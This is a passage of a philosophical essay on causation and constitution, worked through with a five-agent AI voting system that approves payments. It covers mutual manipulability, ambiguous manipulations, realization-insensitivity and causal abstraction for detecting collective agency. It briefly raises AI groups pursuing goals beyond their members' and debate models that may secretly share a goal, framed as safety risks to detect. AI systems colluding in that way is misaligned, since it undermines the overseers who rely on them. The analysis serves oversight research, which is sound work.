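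On this view, an operator can't change the group attitude by intervening on a single request. If a tester forces three yes votes for one new customer, the observer sees one odd payment, and distrust is still the best explanation of everything else. The operator has to change how the system would respond to a whole range of requests, for instance through the prompt or the threshold. The observer will also probably count an agent's stray call to the payment service as the system's own behaviour, because the agent is a part of the system acting on something outside it. A functionalist can instead treat the call as a by-product of that agent's vote.

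Interpretivism has trouble with groups that share all their members. Suppose the same five agents serve as a payments panel and as a fraud panel, and one of the panels freezes an account. An outside observer sees five agents act and can't tell which panel made the decision. An interpretivist can reply that the panels would say which one it was if asked. But agents often shut down once a task is finished, and asking beforehand would not have helped if a last-minute coin toss settled which panel would act. The meeting transcript would show which panel decided. A functionalist can use that evidence, but an interpretivist who does so gives up most of what separates the two views.

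The functionalist view is also more practical for a verdict on one request, because engineers can usually read the votes and the counting code. Interpretivism is better suited to goals that people ascribe to a system after watching it for weeks.

### Craver's test and its conflict with interventionism

If the verdict is an inner state, we can ask what it consists of. Neuroscientists face a similar question about the brain, and in *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Carl Craver drew a test from their experiments. Craver, Glennan and Povich restate it as three conditions in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*. The component must be part of the whole, some change in what the component does must change what the whole does, and some change in what the whole does must change what the component does. Craver called this mutual manipulability. For example, a mouse looking for a hidden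 platform in a pool uses its hippocampus, a brain region that maps places. Interfering with the hippocampus changes the search, and starting the mouse at a different spot in the pool changes the activity in the hippocampus.

A part passes the test only if intervening on it changes the system's behavior and intervening on the behavior changes the part. Blood flow in the brain changes when people do mental tasks, but preventing that change would not stop them from doing the tasks, so Craver excludes blood flow from the mechanism. He classes the heartbeat as a background condition, because people can't complete words without one, but giving them different words to complete doesn't alter it. Krickel takes the heartbeat example from Craver in *Saving the Mutual Manipulability Account of Constitutive Relevance*.

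According to *Why there isn't inter-level causation in mechanisms*, Craver's test forms an inconsistent triad with Woodward's interventionism (the theory of causation behind the test) and the arguments against causation between a whole and its own parts. If intervening on a vote changes the verdict, and intervening on the verdict changes the vote, interventionism makes each a cause of the other. But causes must be distinct from their effects. Craver and colleagues quote David Lewis's remark that speaking a whole sentence does not cause one to speak its first half. Romero avoids the conflict by treating such experiments as fat-handed changes to both levels.

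Bert Leuridan accepts the conclusion that Romero wants to avoid, and treats constitution as causation in both directions. Baumgartner and Gebharter point out that this creates causal loops in which influence passes instantly between a whole and its parts. Woodward's relaxed definition permits interventions on the verdict with respect to the votes, but it then implies that the verdict causes the votes. Baumgartner and Gebharter therefore add that *X* causes *Y* only if some possible intervention changes *X* before it changes *Y*. A whole changes while its parts are changing, so under the amended definition neither causes the other.

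If the agents vote one after another, the first vote may come several seconds before the verdict, and the time condition in the amended definition would count it as a cause. One way to avoid this is to use each vote as it stands when the poll closes, since the agent could have changed it until then.

### Fat-handedness as evidence

If every experiment that changes the verdict also changes the votes by the same act, the experiments alone do not show that the votes make up the verdict. A single cause affecting two unrelated things would produce the same correlations. As with the mimosa, Baumgartner and Gebharter rely on the repeated failure to find a way of changing the whole without changing its parts.

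Baumgartner and Gebharter therefore add a second criterion to mutual manipulability. A set of parts meets it if every intervention on the whole, in the relaxed sense, also causes a change in at least one part in the set. Nobody can try every intervention, so the evidence that a set meets the criterion is inductive, and a new experiment could show that it doesn't.

Suppose an operator changes the group's verdict in three ways, by rewording the prompt, replacing the underlying model, and sending a different request, and at least one vote changes each time. This supports the claim that the votes make up the verdict. If they do, and the new prompt turned all five agents from no to yes, it changed the group's verdict by the same act. The prompt caused both changes, but neither change caused the other, so it would be a mistake to ask whether the prompt reached the group through its members or the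 members through the group. One can still ask whether the change in the members had effects of its own, such as more stray calls.

Fat-handedness is weaker evidence about which parts belong to the whole, because a part can share causes with the whole without helping to make it up. Baumgartner, Casini and Krickel (2020), in *Horizontal Surgicality and Mechanistic Constitution*, illustrate this with an amplifier. Its transistors amplify the signal and also get hot, and a heat sink carries the heat away. Switching on the signal therefore affects both the amplification and the heat sink, though the heat sink does none of the amplifying. A hammer blow that hits both a transistor and a disconnected heat sink can also change the amplification and the heat sink together.

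The criterion also assesses parts as a set rather than one by one, as Krickel objects. A set containing the five votes and an unused log file would pass, because every new verdict changes at least one vote. Allowing only permissible interventions wouldn't help a tester exclude the log file. The relaxed definition lets an intervention change several things at once only if they stand in a relation such as supervenience. As Baumgartner and colleagues point out, a tester would already have to know the base to tell which interventions are permissible, so the definition can't be used to discover it.

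Romero's version does apply to single parts. In Krickel's reconstruction, it requires every intervention on a constituent to also change the whole. She considers this too strict, because different arrangements of parts can often make up the same whole. In a vote count, for example, changing one agent's vote changes the verdict only if exactly two of the other four vote yes, which has a probability of 6 × 0.4² × 0.6² ≈ 0.346. The verdict stays the same on about 65 per cent of requests, so no vote would be a constituent by this standard.

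### Changing one vote, then the log file

Baumgartner and colleagues propose using only "horizontally surgical" interventions. Such an intervention directly changes at most one thing on each level below the whole, and any change in the whole happens at the same time as the change in the part. It may change things on several levels at once, as when changing an agent's vote also changes computations inside that agent. If a horizontally surgical intervention on a part changes the whole, the part is a constituent.

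The proof is by contradiction, with the log file replacing the original example. Suppose a horizontally surgical edit changes the log file and the verdict simultaneously, although the log file is not a constituent of the verdict.

1. The verdict cannot change unless one of its constituents on the same level as the log file changes at the same moment. Let this be a vote.
2. The vote and the log file then change simultaneously, and simultaneous changes do not cause one another.
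3. So the edit changed both of them directly.
4. But a horizontally surgical edit changes at most one thing directly on that level, which contradicts the starting assumption.

Step 1 assumes that a whole has constituents on every level below it, and step 2 assumes that causes come before their effects. Both assumptions seem reasonable for a vote count, though someone who accepts simultaneous causation would reject step 2.

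An experimenter can test a single vote by fixing the other four at two yes and two no, then changing the fifth from no to yes. This changes the verdict from no to yes, so the vote is a constituent. The same test works for each of the other agents. One such case is enough to show that a vote is a constituent, even though the same change makes no difference on most requests. Craver and colleagues discuss a similar case with kidneys. Removing one kidney may not affect how the body regulates its fluids, because the other compensates, but both kidneys are part of the mechanism.

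A new system prompt would fail this test because it reaches all five agents at once. The operator may see the verdict change but can't tell from this alone which agents' votes count towards it. If the designer had mistakenly left one agent's vote out of the count, changing the votes one at a time would reveal the mistake, but a prompt edit probably would not.

Suppose each agent copies its vote to a log file that no program reads. Editing the file does not change the verdict. A request that changes the verdict also changes the file, but only a moment later, because the agents write to it after voting. Like the working heat sink, the log file is an effect of the constituents and contributes nothing to the whole.

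The horizontal surgicality test does not prove that the log file is irrelevant, because Baumgartner and colleagues have shown only that passing it is enough to count as a constituent. They are tempted to say that every constituent must pass, but they leave a full defence of this claim for later.

Craver's test is no clearer about whether the log file is relevant. *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* (Baumgartner and Casini, 2025) quotes a passage in which he calls a part irrelevant if manipulation fails in both directions. For the log file, manipulation fails in only one direction. But Craver excludes blood flow because manipulation fails in one direction, and by that standard the log file is irrelevant too. An engineer can confirm this by checking that no program opens the file.

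### Memory, messages and the phases of a decision

Both fat-handedness and horizontal surgicality treat the group attitude as a single variable, which suits a quick vote. But in many multi-agent systems, the group attitude takes longer to form. The agents might hold an opening poll, exchange messages, read notes from a shared memory and then vote again. Krickel argues that one variable is too crude for a process like this, and suggests dividing the process into temporal parts.

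On her account, a component is constitutively relevant to a process if it is a spatial part of the process, some phase of the process causes the component's activity, and that activity causes some phase of the process. In the pool experiment, entering the water affects the mouse's hippocampus, which then affects how soon the mouse finds the platform. None of these causes overlaps with its effect, so the whole never has to cause its own parts. The account also doesn't depend on fat-handed evidence, because a tester needs to find two causal connections, not show that all possible interventions have something in common.

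A message that one agent sends after the opening poll is an outside cause of the final verdict, because it comes before the final vote. The same message is a constituent of the deliberation if the poll prompted it and it changed the final vote. Notes in the common memory are an outside cause if somebody wrote them before the request arrived and the deliberation does not alter them, since no earlier phase of the deliberation produced them. Notes that agents write after the opening poll and read before the final vote are constituents of the deliberation, for the same reason as the message.

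Krickel's conditions concern particular episodes. She admits that scientists cannot intervene on something that has already happened, and suggests comparing episodes that are as similar as possible. This is hard to do with mice, but with software an operator can often restore a saved state, delete one message and run the rest of the discussion again. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the operator would also have to hold that randomness constant or repeat each run many times.

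Craver and colleagues have also come to describe a phenomenon as a process that runs from an input to an output, and they count whatever lies causally between the two as constitutively relevant. To show that a component lies between them, an experimenter starts the input while blocking the component and checks whether the output changes. The experimenter also stimulates the component to see whether the output occurs, and starts the input normally to see whether the component becomes active. The component's activity must be of the same kind and in a similar range in all three experiments.

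Baumgartner and Casini object that the new test makes constitutive explanation a form of causal explanation and can no longer show that something is not a constituent. *Rethinking interlevel experiments* likewise concludes that the test reduces constitution to causal mediation. Baumgartner and Casini prefer the No De-Coupling theory, which develops the fat-handedness proposal. In *Constitutive Relevance in Interlevel Experiments*, Şerban and Holm summarise it as the view that constitution best explains why nobody can break the link that common causes create between a whole and its parts.

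An operator may not mind if constitution turns out to be causal mediation, since it is useful to know what lies between a request and a payment. But which parts count as constituents then depends on where one decides the process ends. The executor is a constituent of the group's attitude if the output is the payment, because it then lies between input and output, but not if the output is the result of the count. Somebody has to choose the output before running any test, since the choice cannot be settled by experiment.

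### Why the threshold has no clear place

The tests give these results for a verdict on a single request:

| Part of the system | Does changing it alone change the verdict? | Does it change when a new request changes the verdict? | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent's vote | Yes, if exactly two of the other four vote yes | Often | Constituent |
| Log file that no program reads | No | Yes, a moment later | Irrelevant |
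| Common memory, written before the request | Sometimes, by first changing votes | No | Outside cause |
| Threshold, raised from three to four | Yes, if exactly three agents vote yes | No | Unclear |

The answers for the threshold are much the same as for the memory, but the threshold does not act by changing votes. Suppose three agents have voted yes and the poll has closed. Raising the threshold from three to four immediately turns the verdict from yes to no without changing any votes. This looks like a horizontally surgical intervention, which would make the threshold a constituent. Comparing the count with four instead of three is something the counting program does, so this fits Baumgartner and colleagues' concern with what parts do, even though the threshold itself is only a setting.

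Baumgartner and Gebharter's criterion also favours including the threshold. A set of parts containing only the votes fails the criterion, because an operator can change the verdict by moving the threshold without changing any vote. Adding the threshold makes the set pass. Including the log file doesn't affect whether a set passes.

The threshold, by contrast, resembles the heartbeat in Craver's example. The system can't reach a verdict without a threshold, but changing the request doesn't change the threshold. Krickel's conditions exclude it for a similar reason, because no earlier phase of the decision sets it. They would include it if the agents could vote on the threshold before voting on the payment.

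Baumgartner and Gebharter noticed a related ambiguity in Craver's work. In one place he says that the whole supervenes on the organised activities of its components, which suggests that the supervenience base includes the causal connections between them. Elsewhere he mentions only the components' behaviour. Baumgartner and Gebharter include only behaviour, because on Woodward's theory the connections cannot change unless some of the connected variables do. That reasoning does not apply to the votes, which determine the verdict only together with the threshold. The same problem arises with communication channels when a designer changes who can write to whom rather than what anyone writes.

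The difficulty may come from an ambiguity in the phrase "the group's attitude", which can refer to the verdict on one request or to the way the system turns requests into verdicts. Baumgartner and Casini draw a similar distinction for a worm that backs away when somebody taps its head. Tapping it changes the input to this behaviour, but changing the behaviour itself means changing how the worm responds to taps, for instance by rewiring its brain.

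The base for the verdict on one request includes the votes. It should also include the threshold if somebody might change it, because otherwise the base does not determine the verdict. The base for the system's standing policy contains the threshold and the agents' tendencies to vote one way or the other. The votes on a particular request are only one application of that policy. If an operator raises the threshold while no requests are coming in, the policy changes even though the system has reached no new verdicts.

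## Testing whether setting the group attitude has one definite effect

Even when we know exactly what a verdict's base contains, "make the verdict yes" can be an incomplete instruction. In the five-agent system, an operator could produce a yes verdict by setting any three, any four or all five agents to yes. If these options have different consequences, there is no single answer to what the verdict causes.

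### Ambiguous manipulations

Theories of causal inference usually assume that when we set a variable directly, it doesn't matter how we set it. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (2004), argue that this often fails for variables defined in terms of other variables. They call a manipulation ambiguous when the value one aims for leaves open the values of the underlying variables that do the causal work. They illustrate this with the total cholesterol example that Woodward took from them, and invent two sets of figures for how the risk of heart disease depends on high-density (HDL) and low-density (LDL) cholesterol:

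| HDL | LDL | Total | Heart disease, first example | Heart disease, second example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 | 0.8 |

In the first example, a patient with high LDL and high HDL has a risk of 0.3. A doctor could bring the patient's total cholesterol down to medium by lowering either one. Lowering LDL reduces the risk to 0.1, but lowering HDL raises it to 0.8, so lowering total cholesterol has no single effect on the heart.

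Observing people who already have medium total cholesterol does not show what setting the total to medium would do. Spirtes and Scheines suppose that 20 per cent of people have high HDL and 40 per cent have high LDL, independently of each other. Most people with a medium total then have the harmful combination of low HDL and high LDL, and about 61 per cent of all people with a medium total have heart disease. Neither way of setting the total to medium would produce that figure.

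One could answer the question of what a medium total does to the heart by giving the whole range of effects, averaging over them using a prior guess about how likely each is, or saying that one can't tell, and Spirtes and Scheines accept all three answers. It is misleading to report one possible effect as if it were the only one, and they point out that a randomised trial does exactly this. A trial of one drug might find a risk of 0.1, and nothing in its results would show that another drug with the same effect on the total could produce a risk of 0.8. Similarly, an operator who compares an old and a new version of a multi-agent system on randomly assigned requests measures the effect of only one way of changing the verdict.

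Whether a manipulation is ambiguous depends on which effect is being considered. In the second example, the risk of heart disease is 0.3 for both kinds of medium total cholesterol, so setting the total to medium has what Spirtes and Scheines call a determinate effect on heart disease. But HDL also raises the probability of another disease from 0.2 to 0.9, so the same manipulation has an ambiguous effect on that disease.

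Methods for finding causes in data usually assume that two things are statistically independent only because of how the causes are arranged, not because some numbers happen to match. The second example breaks this assumption, since the mix of HDL and LDL makes no difference to the risk to the heart only because the two middle risks are both exactly 0.3. Spirtes and Scheines have to modify the assumption to allow for such cases. A match like this would be a coincidence in biology, but it is expected when an executor receives only the verdict, because the executor can't respond to what produced it.

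### One verdict, sixteen vote patterns

The executor pays after any of the 16 vote patterns that produce a yes verdict, so setting the verdict to yes has one definite effect on whether it pays.

The effect on stray calls is ambiguous because the expected number under a yes verdict is 0.3 with three yes votes and 0.5 with five. Changing the verdict from no to yes can raise the expected number by as little as 0.1, if one agent switches to make a third yes vote, or by as much as 0.5, if all five agents switch. Comparing the averages for the two verdicts in the logs gives an estimated rise of about 0.19. Like the 61 per cent for cholesterol, this figure reflects the usual mix of cases and may not match the effect of any particular change.

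An effect can be random without being ambiguous. Suppose the payment service randomly rejects one payment in a hundred. A yes verdict then gives a 99 per cent chance of payment, which is still one definite effect because the chance is the same for all 16 patterns. Stray calls also happen by chance, but their probability depends on the pattern, so the effect of a yes verdict on them is ambiguous.

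If the agents are alike, every change from a no verdict to a yes verdict adds expected stray calls, so at least the direction of the effect is certain. If they differ, it may not be. Suppose only the fifth agent has access to the payment service. It votes yes in 11 of the 16 voting patterns that produce a yes verdict, with 0.1 expected stray calls, and no in the other five, with none. Suppose also that only the fifth agent and one other have voted yes, so the verdict is no. An operator could reverse the verdict by adding a third yes vote, which would leave the expected number of stray calls at 0.1. Switching the fifth agent to no and the other three to yes would also reverse the verdict, but would reduce the number to zero. The question of what a yes verdict does to stray calls is then as badly posed as the question about cholesterol.

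One remedy is to specify the manipulation more fully, for example by having agents one, two and three vote yes and the others no. This gives a definite answer, but only about the effect of those particular votes. Setting the verdict itself has a definite effect only if that effect is the same whichever votes produce the verdict.

### Realization-insensitivity

List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle* (2009), describe such effects. They start from the idea that a cause makes a difference to its effect. On their definition, *F* makes a difference to *G* if and only if both of these hold:

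- if *F* were present, *G* would be present;
- if *F* were absent, *G* would be absent.

The statement "if *F* were present, *G* would be present" is assessed by looking at the situations most like the actual one in which *F* is present. In David Lewis's theory, no other situation is as similar to the actual one as the actual one itself, so the statement is automatically true whenever *F* and *G* both occurred. List and Menzies drop this requirement and let several situations tie for the closest, so *G* has to be present in every one of them that contains *F*.

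This definition rules out causes that are too broad or too narrow. Suppose a drug cures an illness only at doses of 150 mg or more, and a patient recovers after taking exactly 150 mg. List and Menzies say that taking at least 150 mg caused the recovery. Taking more than 50 mg is too broad, because 100 mg would not have worked. Taking exactly 150 mg is too narrow, because 200 mg would have worked as well. They make the same point about experiments at Caltech, where Richard Andersen's group recorded neurons in monkeys and used the firing rates to predict, with 67.5 per cent accuracy, which of eight targets a monkey would reach for. Many different sequences of firing give the same average rate, and List and Menzies argue that the monkey's intention, rather than the exact sequence, caused the reach.

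A majority vote works like the drug, with a threshold of three votes in place of 150 mg. If agents one, two and three vote yes, the executor pays. The verdict makes a difference to the payment, because the executor always pays after a yes verdict and never after a no verdict. The exact pattern of votes fails this test. The five closest alternatives each change a single vote. Three of them remove a yes vote and stop the payment, but the other two add a yes vote, and the executor still pays. So it isn't true that without this exact pattern there would have been no payment. List and Menzies call this downwards exclusion, because the higher-level cause excludes the lower-level one, which is the reverse of what the exclusion argument concludes.

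Exclusion can also go upwards, with the individual votes excluding the group verdict as a cause. Suppose a monitoring program sends an alert only when all five agents vote yes, and they all vote yes on some request. The unanimous vote made the difference to the alert, but the yes verdict did not, because four yes votes would have produced the same verdict without setting off the alert.

Downwards exclusion occurs when the higher-level causal relation is realization-insensitive. List and Menzies call a relation realization-insensitive if the effect would still have occurred in at least some of the closest situations in which other lower-level states realized the higher-level state. If the effect would not have occurred in any of them, the relation is realization-sensitive, and they prove that the higher-level state and its realizer can then both be causes.

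An operator needs more than "at least some". The difference-making test is stricter, since it requires the effect in all the closest situations in which the verdict is yes, but it may still miss patterns that are further away. Suppose five agents vote on a payment, and a fraud filter blocks any payment approved unanimously. When only three agents have voted yes, unanimity is two votes away, so the verdict could pass the test. Yet a later edit that swung all five agents to yes would produce a yes verdict and no payment. To remove the ambiguity, the effect has to be the same for every pattern that the operator's changes might produce. The rest of this discussion uses "realization-insensitive" in that stronger sense.

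The answers also depend on which situations count as closest. If agents four and five had instructions never to approve anything, no nearby pattern would add a fourth yes vote. The exact pattern would then count as a cause of the payment alongside the verdict. List and Menzies accept that such choices depend on context, and suggest that causal claims in the higher-level sciences typically have to hold however the higher-level properties are realized. In *Mental Manipulations and the Problem of Causal Exclusion*, Shapiro agrees that Kim's argument relies on a slanted conception of causation, but objects that List and Menzies put too much weight on the distinction between sensitive and insensitive properties.

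### Woodward's condition

List and Menzies restrict their paper to deterministic causes and to properties that are simply present or absent. Stray calls need something that handles probabilities. Woodward has a related condition that does: once the higher-level variable has its value, further changes in what realizes it make no difference to the effect. For an effect *Y* of the five-agent system, this means that any two vote patterns *b* and *b′* with the same verdict must satisfy

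P(*Y* | do(*B* = *b*)) = P(*Y* | do(*B* = *b′*)).

The executor's payment passes the test and the stray calls fail it. Stern and Eva's screening-off test, which uses observed frequencies, gives the same answers here, but setting the votes can save a lot of time. By a standard calculation, a tester needs about 140 runs with three yes votes and another 140 with five to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between 0.3 and 0.5 stray calls. Unanimous yes votes occur on about one request in a hundred, so a tester relying on the logs would have to wait for nearly 14,000 requests. A tester who sets the votes has to make the agents actually vote yes, because overwriting their recorded votes would change the verdict without changing what the agents do next.

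Woodward endorses Menzies' use of interventionism against the exclusion argument but disagrees with him about proportionality, the requirement that a cause be neither too broad nor too narrow for its effect. Woodward rejects downwards exclusion because, unlike List and Menzies, he does not treat proportionality as part of what it is to be a cause. He holds that the verdict can be the better cause to cite without being the only one.

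He traces part of the disagreement to what "if the cause had been absent" means. List and Menzies look at the closest situations without the exact pattern, which include some with a fourth yes vote. An interventionist can ask about any other setting of the votes. If a tester sets only agents one and two to yes, the payment stops, so the pattern also counts as a cause on the interventionist test.

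Woodward's view seems safer for someone overseeing such a system. Downwards exclusion could suggest that the votes did not matter, even though reversing any one of the three yes votes would have prevented the payment. List and Menzies could reply that they exclude only the exact pattern, and that a single agent's vote may pass their test. That is correct, but readers of an incident report could easily miss the distinction.

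### Two models and a translation

A causal model that contains the votes cannot also contain the verdict without breaking a standard rule for such models, which Weslake (2024), in *Exclusion Excluded*, calls Independent Manipulability. The rule requires that the variables in any proper subset can be set to every combination of their values. Under a fixed majority rule, nobody can combine five yes votes with a no verdict.

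Causal abstraction solves this by using two models, a detailed one and a simple one, with a translation between them. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, take the idea from Rubenstein and colleagues (2017) and from Beckers and Halpern (2019), and extend it to groups of agents. For the five-agent system it works as follows:

1. Write down the two models. The detailed one contains the five votes and the payment. The simple one contains the verdict and the payment.
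2. Translate values. A map *τ* turns each of the 32 vote patterns into a verdict and leaves the payment as it is.
3. Translate interventions. A map *ω* turns "set the votes to *b*" into "set the verdict to the result that *b* gives".
4. Compare two routes. Either carry out the intervention in the detailed model and translate the outcome, or translate the intervention and carry it out in the simple model. Both routes must give the same probabilities:

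P_detailed(*τ*(outcome) | do(*b*)) = P_simple(outcome | do(*ω*(*b*))).

This must hold for every intervention that *ω* translates and also when nobody intervenes. With no intervention, the simple model must therefore assign a probability of 0.317 to a yes verdict.

When the outcome is payment, the detailed and simple models give the same result. Setting either three or five yes votes in the detailed model leads to a payment, and so does setting the verdict to yes in the simple model.

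If we add stray calls, the simple model fails. In the detailed model, the probability of at least one stray call is 0.271 after three yes votes (1 − 0.9³) and 0.410 after five (1 − 0.9⁵). Both settings translate into "set the verdict to yes", for which the simple model can give only one probability, so it will be wrong for at least one of them.

Replacing the verdict with the number of yes votes repairs the model. That number determines the payment and the probability of stray calls, so the two routes agree for both effects. This repair works only if the agents are alike. If only the fifth agent can reach the payment service, the model has to record that agent's vote separately. An operator can learn from a failed abstraction what to record besides the verdict.

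The translation *ω* need not cover every intervention. For instance, it can leave out setting a single vote, because that usually leaves the verdict open. Somebody could abuse this freedom to rescue a poor model by leaving out the interventions on which it fails. Jørgensen and colleagues add no general restriction to prevent this, and hold that any further limits have to come from the particular application. They also define a stricter relation, strong abstraction, in which every setting of the simple model must correspond to at least one detailed intervention. The five-agent model of payment satisfies this, because 16 ways of setting the five votes produce a yes verdict and 16 produce a no.

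If the routes agree, an operator can treat a change in many votes as one change in the verdict, but only to predict the effects in the model. Because the agreement is only about predictions, it cannot settle Baumgartner's question of whether the verdict itself causes anything.

### Treating a group as one agent

A group can reach verdicts without having goals. Jørgensen and colleagues ask when several AI systems together form an agent whose goals differ from those of its members. They regard such an agent as a safety risk. On their behavioural view, which is similar to the interpretivists', a group is a collective agent if we can predict what it does by treating it as a single rational agent with a goal.

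The models have one layer of ordinary variables, such as votes and payments, and another of mechanism variables, each of which describes how one ordinary variable responds to its causes. For an agent's vote, the mechanism variable is the agent's voting policy. Changing the policy is a soft intervention on the vote, because it changes how the agent responds without fixing what it does on a given request. Policies can depend on one another, as when each player in a game adapts to the others.

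A mechanism variable counts as an agent, relative to a goal and a standard of rationality, if it responds rationally to that goal whatever the other mechanisms are. The main standard here is best response, which means choosing a policy that maximises the goal's expected value given everyone else's policies. This standard alone would make everything an agent, because any behaviour is a best response for someone who values all outcomes equally. An agent therefore counts as non-trivial only if its policy differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms.

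Jørgensen and colleagues' first example is the actor-critic method in machine learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. One part, the critic, tries to predict accurately how much reward each action will bring. The other, the actor, picks the action with the highest predicted reward. Neither part has reward as its goal, but the system as a whole seems to pursue reward. They prove that a model with a single reward-maximising agent is a strong abstraction of the two-part model.

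Suppose action 0 leads to state 1 with probability 0.1, action 1 leads there with probability 0.8, and otherwise the system ends in state 0. Reward follows state 0 with probability 0.2 and state 1 with probability 0.9. An accurate critic predicts 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.27 for action 0 and 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.76 for action 1, so the actor chooses action 1. If we swap the rewards of the two states, the predictions become 0.83 and 0.34, and the actor switches to action 0. A single agent that maximised reward would make the same choices. But the single-agent model has no critic, so we can't use it to predict what happens if somebody tampers with the critic.

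Shared goals do not guarantee a collective agent. In another of their examples, two agents each choose 0 or 1, and each receives a payoff of 1 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1, and nothing if they differ. A single agent controlling both choices would always pick 1 for both, but two separate agents can get stuck on 0 because neither gains by switching alone. The pair is therefore not a collective agent under best response, but it becomes one if each agent chooses expecting the other to adapt to its choice.

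The paper's Proposition 16 gives conditions that rule out collective agency. Suppose that the simple model is a strong abstraction of the detailed one, and that a single decision in it stands for the decisions of several members. That decision is not a non-trivial agent if

- the translation keeps all the information about the inputs to the decision, so that no two different inputs look the same in the simple model; and
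- each member's policy is fixed, whatever happens to the other mechanisms.

The proof takes any two settings of the other mechanisms in the simple model. Because the abstraction is strong, each setting has an intervention in the detailed model that produces it. The members' policies are fixed, so the members respond to their inputs in the same way under both interventions. The translation merges no inputs, so the group decision in the simple model does too. The group's policy is therefore the same under every setting, which means the group is not a non-trivial agent, because such an agent's policy has to change at least once.

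The requirement about inputs matters because a summary can make a fixed policy look flexible. If the group treats two kinds of request differently but the simple model calls both "a refund", the group may seem to change its attitude to refunds when one kind becomes more common, even though no member has changed.

Each agent in our five-agent system votes yes with probability 0.4 whatever the executor or the payment service does. By Proposition 16, the panel is therefore not a non-trivial agent. Its verdicts have a definite effect on payments, but it pursues no goal in this sense. The result would be less reassuring for a panel of real language models, because a model whose parameters and instructions stay the same technically has a fixed policy even if it reads about its situation and adapts. Someone who draws it that way may conclude that no collective agent exists, even though the panel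 adjusts to every new rule it reads about.

### Five countries and 1,000 citizens

Jørgensen and colleagues also ran a simulation to see whether they could treat a change in many members as a change in one group. Five simulated countries, with between 99 and 412 citizens each and 1,000 in total, vote on how much to pollute. Citizen *i* of country *c* has the utility

*U*_ci = *a*_ci *q*_c − *b*_ci *q*_c² − *d*_ci *Q*²,

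where *q*_c is the country's pollution and *Q* is the world total. Citizens gain something from their own country's pollution, with diminishing returns, and lose from the total. An intervention lowers each citizen's *a* by some amount *λ*, as a tax or a campaign might.

In the simple model, each country is one agent with a utility of the same form but with its own coefficients *A*_c, *B*_c and *D*_c. If every country makes its best response to the others, its pollution is

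*q*_c = *A*_c/(2*B*_c) − (*D*_c/*B*_c) *Q*.

Jørgensen and colleagues used a neural network to translate interventions. It took the 1,000 changes in citizens' preferences as input and returned the ratio *A*_c/*B*_c for each country. They assumed that these interventions don't change the other ratio, *D*_c/*B*_c, and estimated it separately. They trained the network on 1,000 interventions and tested it on 500 new ones.

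They compared three voting rules. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule (VCG), payments between citizens make it worthwhile to report one's true preferences, and the country then picks the level that maximises the sum of its citizens' utilities. Median voting picks the middle vote. Random dictator picks one citizen at random and follows that citizen's preferences. The baseline always predicts the pollution levels that would occur without any intervention, averaged over the possible dictators in the case of random dictator. The errors are average absolute errors, added up over the five countries:

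| Voting rule | Error of the country model | Error of the baseline | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median voting | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

The VCG result is exact by construction. The sum of the citizens' utilities has the same form as each citizen's utility, so the country maximises a utility whose *A*_c is the sum of its citizens' remaining *a*'s. The error of 0.062 comes from the network's imperfect learning. VCG also shows realization-insensitivity. Lowering one citizen's *a* by 0.1 has the same effect on pollution as lowering ten citizens' *a*'s by 0.01 each, because only the total matters. The two changes would affect individual citizens' welfare differently, so here too, whether the group-level description works depends on which effect is being measured.

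Median voting carries no such guarantee, and its low error looks like evidence that the countries behave as agents. The evidence is weaker than it looks. Take any five pollution levels and any fixed values of *D*_c/*B*_c. Choosing

*A*_c/*B*_c = 2(*q*_c + (*D*_c/*B*_c) *Q*)

for each country makes the simple model reproduce those levels exactly. The network receives the changes for all 1,000 citizens before it produces any country's number. A flexible enough network could therefore fit any rule under which preferences determine pollution, whether or not the countries respond to one another as single agents would. A stricter test would let each country's number depend only on that country's own citizens, as the paper's formal definition requires, and check the predictions when preferences change abroad.

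The failure under random dictator is also hard to interpret, because pollution depends on which citizens the lottery picks and the network has no information about that. No single prediction can be accurate for every draw, and the baseline does badly too. A simple model that treats each country's preferences as random might match the range of outcomes much better.

Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept that puts simplicity before realism. It shows that one can state precisely, and try to measure, whether many changes in members amount to one change in a group. They did not test any language models. An appendix discusses possible uses, such as checking whether two models that are supposed to oppose each other in a debate are pursuing a common goal. The simulation's designers could write down the citizens' utility functions, but an operator applying the method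 to such models would have to estimate a substitute from the agents' behavior.

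## Changing a shared system prompt

Changing the shared system prompt of the five-agent system looks more like five interventions than one, because each agent receives the prompt separately. Suppose the operator adds a sentence that makes the agents more willing to pay, so that each now votes yes with probability 0.6 instead of 0.4, and nothing else changes.

### One prompt, five votes

In the causal graph, the prompt causes each of the five votes. The rest of the graph stays the same. The votes make up the verdict, the verdict leads to the executor's payment, and each yes vote causes a stray call with probability 0.1.

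Exchanging 0.4 for 0.6 reverses the distribution of votes, so three, four and five yes votes now have the probabilities that two, one and none had before:

P(*G* = yes) = 0.3456 + 0.2592 + 0.0778 ≈ 0.683.

The expected number of stray calls is 5 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.3. Per request, the edit has these effects (the changes come from unrounded figures):

| | Old prompt | New prompt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
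| Payments by the executor | 0.317 | 0.683 | +0.365 |
| Stray calls | 0.2 | 0.3 | +0.1 |
| All calls to the payment service | 0.517 | 0.983 | +0.465 |

Every route from the prompt to the executor's payment runs through votes that a program counts. The edit therefore meets the relaxed definition's requirement about routes for an intervention on the group's verdict with respect to the payment. It doesn't meet that requirement with respect to the total number of calls, because a little over a fifth of the increase in calls comes through routes that bypass the verdict.

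The operator can detect the side path in the logs by sorting requests by verdict. The executor pays after every yes verdict under both prompts, but stray calls rise from 0.331 to 0.361 after a yes and from 0.139 to 0.169 after a no. The verdict cannot explain these increases because each comparison holds it fixed. The comparison is harder to interpret with real requests because more willing agents also approve weaker ones. The yes verdicts under the two prompts therefore concern different cases, and some cases may lead to more stray calls than others.

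### The switch condition

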